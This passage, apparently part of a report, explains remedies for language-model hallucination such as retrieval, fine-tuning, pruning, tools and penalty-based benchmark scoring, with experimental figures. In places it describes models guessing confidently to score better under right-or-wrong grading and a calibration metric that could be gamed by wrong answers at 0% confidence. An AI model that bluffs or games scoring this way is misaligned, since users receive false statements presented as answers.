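In retrieval, a program looks up documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The documents can come from a fixed collection or a web search. The model then doesn't need to have stored the fact in its parameters during training.

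Retrieval can work from a single document, whereas training usually needs many repetitions of a fact. Storing facts externally also takes little space. The dates in the register of a million birthdays come to 8.5 million bits, which is more than four times what Model B can hold but only about one megabyte in a database.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave three different titles and dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001, and any catalogue entry would have given the correct title and year.

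In Hu and colleagues' experiment on pairs of similar scientists, putting the scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the models' errors. This is the best case for retrieval, because the researchers supplied the right text and the models didn't have to find it.

A real search sometimes finds nothing useful, for example when the question asks for a birthday that nobody has published. Suppose the search finds the right page for 90 per cent of questions, and the model answers 97 per cent of those correctly but only 20 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 89 per cent, and three-quarters of its remaining errors come from the questions on which the search failed. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing on those questions.

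Adding more documents to the prompt can also make the right one harder to use. Wang and colleagues put many separate facts in a prompt and asked about ones near the middle, in words that didn't match the text. Errors increased with the number of facts. To illustrate why, they calculated that a model with a working memory of 320 bits, given facts with ten possible values each, would have a minimum error rate of 1 per cent with 100 facts in the prompt and 65 per cent with 1,000. They presented this as an analogy, not an estimate of any real model's working memory.

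Retrieval usually doesn't fix a miscalculation. A model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK already has the word in its prompt, so a search helps only if someone has published the count. Documents about encryption don't help Model C unless one of them contains the key or the decrypted row.

### More training text and fine-tuning

Developers can also add the missing facts to the training data. This gives Model A the information it lacks, but a real network may not retain Holdner's row from a single copy. Repeating a fact makes training more likely to use capacity for it. In a training run of fixed length, however, every extra copy replaces other text.

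Recall failures call for different wording more than for extra copies, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with varied biographies showed.

Training a model on new facts can also give it more than it can retain. When Wang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on a growing number of invented facts, its accuracy fell earlier on paraphrased questions than on direct ones. A developer who tests only the wording used in training could therefore miss the start of the decline.

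Many developers add facts after pretraining by fine-tuning the model on a smaller set of examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this makes models hallucinate more. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, the hallucination rate fell at first and then rose. The length of the training run therefore matters, and an early check could be misleadingly good.

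One plausible explanation for the rise is that the examples not only teach facts but also, like pretraining, reward the model for stating dates it doesn't know instead of abstaining. It may then do the same for people who aren't in the examples.

The later experiments by Wang and colleagues address only part of this question. Their models remained at chance level on invented entities outside the training set, so learning some facts didn't help with the others. But the models had to answer every question with a digit, and the tests covered only invented entities. The results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning made the models less willing to abstain or damaged what they already knew.

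### Larger models and data pruning

A larger model is the direct remedy for limited storage capacity. It may also recall facts better or carry out more steps, because larger models usually have more layers. It does not help with a fact that the training data neither state nor imply.

Data pruning is an alternative that keeps the model the same size by removing some facts from the training text so that the model can learn the others properly. Xu and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues (2026) on pruning under limited capacity, alongside the study by Gu and colleagues. In Gu and colleagues' study, a model that had learned almost none of a large set of biographies learned many of them after the researchers removed some and repeated the rest more often.

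In theory, pruning shouldn't increase the number of right answers when all facts are equally common, because an ideal learner does at least as well with an imprecise record of every fact. Pruning worked in that experiment because real training isn't ideal.

Pruning can also help when wrong answers are especially harmful. Wang and colleagues work through a case with 5,000 questions and ten possible answers to each. A learner that has seen the answers to 1,000 of them and has 640 bits of memory gets at least 53 per cent of the seen facts wrong. The same memory could hold 192 facts exactly. If the learner knew which questions its memory covers, without using any memory for that record, it could answer those 192 correctly and abstain on all the others.

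| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 facts, stored imprecisely | 469 | 531 | 4,000 |
| 192 facts, stored exactly | 192 | 0 | 4,808 |

If a right answer earns one point, the pruned memory scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. Developers who also use retrieval can lose fewer right answers by pruning facts that a search finds easily.

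### Two mismatched remedies

The same example shows that adding memory helps little when most errors come from missing data. If the learner has to answer all 5,000 questions, its minimum error rate is 83 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculate that four times as much memory would reduce its error rate on the seen facts from 53 to 10 per cent. But its total error rate would fall only to 74 per cent, because four-fifths of the questions are about facts it has never seen.

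The developer could have predicted this, because errors on seen facts contributed only 11 of the 83 percentage points, and extra memory could not have removed more than that. If storage per parameter is constant, four times the memory requires four times the parameters, and a dense model then needs about four times as much computation for each answer.

The opposite mistake is to add facts when a model can't retain the ones it has. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,048 facts with their smallest adapter, its error rate was that of a model that knew about 1,780 of them perfectly and guessed the rest. With 8,192 facts the equivalent number was still about 1,780, and with 28,672 it fell to about 510.

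By this measure, training on four times as many facts took about four times as much training, but the model retained no more knowledge. With fourteen times as many facts, it retained less than a third of the original amount, although this fraction is imprecise because the error rate was so close to chance. The largest adapter retained the equivalent of about 7,240 of the 8,192 facts, so increasing capacity worked where adding data had not. Longer training might also have worked.

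### Reasoning, calculators and code

Written reasoning lets a model carry out more steps than fit into one pass, and can help it recall stored facts. It can also reduce how much the model needs to store, because the model can work out some answers from others. Wang and colleagues calculate a case in which a learner sees 250 facts and has 160 bits of memory. If each fact answers only one of 5,000 questions, the minimum error rate is 88 per cent. It falls to 72 per cent if the learner can derive ten answers from each fact.

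A calculator or a short program is more reliable than written reasoning for problems with a known procedure. A program that checks each letter of DEEPSEEK will always count one D. But the model still has to choose the right procedure and write it correctly. In tests by Sayeedi and colleagues, the models' programs often failed even on the polynomial-time problems.

A tool can supply a missing fact only if it has access to that fact. A calculator can subtract a birth year from the current year, but it can't find the birth year. The non-hallucinating system that Kalai and colleagues describe therefore needs a database as well as a calculator.

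For computationally hard problems, ordinary tools only help on instances small enough to solve. For larger instances, someone has to change the problem by supplying missing information or accepting an approximate answer. A short program can decrypt Holdner's row if it has the key, but there is no useful approximation without it, because a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. Other hard problems have useful approximations. For example, if travelling directly between two places is never longer than going through a third, a standard algorithm quickly finds a round trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. A model that uses it can state this guarantee, but can't claim to have found the shortest route. If neither a key nor an approximation is available, the model has to abstain.

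### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from influential leaderboards, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may score lower than a false answer.

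Guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring. If there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, then at least one has a probability above zero of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. On 365 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses would on average score one point and make 364 false statements.

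Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, the same 4,326 factual questions they used for the four frontier models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and scored slightly higher than o4-mini (21.8 against 20.2 per cent).

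Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

### The penalty for a confidence target

To discourage guessing, a benchmark can deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns nothing. If a model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

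$$q - L(1-q).$$

This is above zero only if $q > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The September 2025 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the right formula but lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which the version in *Nature* corrects to 3. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 70 per cent sure has an expected score of −0.2 for answering, so it should abstain. With a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a target of two-thirds, its expected score is +0.1, so it should answer.

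Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

Many human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule, but evaluations of language models have generally applied penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and adding it to the benchmarks developers already use, instead of creating more special tests for hallucination. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does best when it is low. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains.

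Developers have started to use penalties in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that deducts one point for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. They consider this better than plain accuracy, but a single target can't suit every situation, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

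### How often models err and what abstention costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make models abstain. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it gives none. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The percentages of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so rounding could put them off by a point or two.

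| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

These rates don't carry over to everyday use, because SimpleQA contains questions as obscure as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The comparison between models is also rough, since the researchers used default settings and didn't control for cost.

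The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also 3 to 13 percentage points of right ones. For GPT-5, it removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers and 7 of right ones, so it raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty has to be about half a point. With no penalty, the check lowers every model's score, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

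Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. With a penalty of one point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised them further, to 0.30 and 0.26. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they still answered too often. The experiment changed only the prompts and the number of answers, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if its developer also used the penalties as rewards in training.

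How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it chooses which questions to skip. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so it had lost few right answers by abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its right answers rose by 9 points when it was prompted to guess. If it then answered nearly all the questions it had skipped, more than a quarter of the additional answers were right.

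### Why abstention doesn't replace diagnosis

If abstention prevents false statements whatever their cause, someone who needs only that protection can reasonably use it without finding the cause. For example, a hospital that uses a model to answer questions about drug doses can require it to abstain when unsure without knowing whether its errors come from missing data or limited capacity.

A model can abstain on the right questions only if its wrong answers differ detectably from its right ones, which depends partly on the cause of the errors. Suppose a system applies the consistency check to birthdays. A model that has never seen a person's birthday and guesses evenly among 365 dates will repeat the same date only once in 365 times, so the check catches almost all of its errors. If a model has narrowed the birthday down to two dates and guesses evenly between them, its answers will agree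 half the time, and half of those agreements will be on the wrong date. A model that always answers "9 October" will pass every time, whether or not the date is right.

Limited capacity can be even harder to handle. Xu and colleagues proved that when true facts are rare among the plausible claims, raising the threshold for answering can't remove all the false claims without removing nearly all the true ones. In that case, the developer has to add capacity or reduce the number of facts the model has to store before abstention can work well.

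Abstention also leaves the user without an answer that another remedy might supply. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what PGGB stands for, and all three invented an expansion. "I don't know" would have been better, but a web search could have supplied the correct answer, "Production Guild of Great Britain".

GPT-5-mini left 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. To reduce that share, its developer must find out which of the missing answers need a search, which need more reasoning and which the model has stored but can't recall. No further work on the model will reveal a stranger's unpublished birthday or the contents of a message encrypted with an unknown key.
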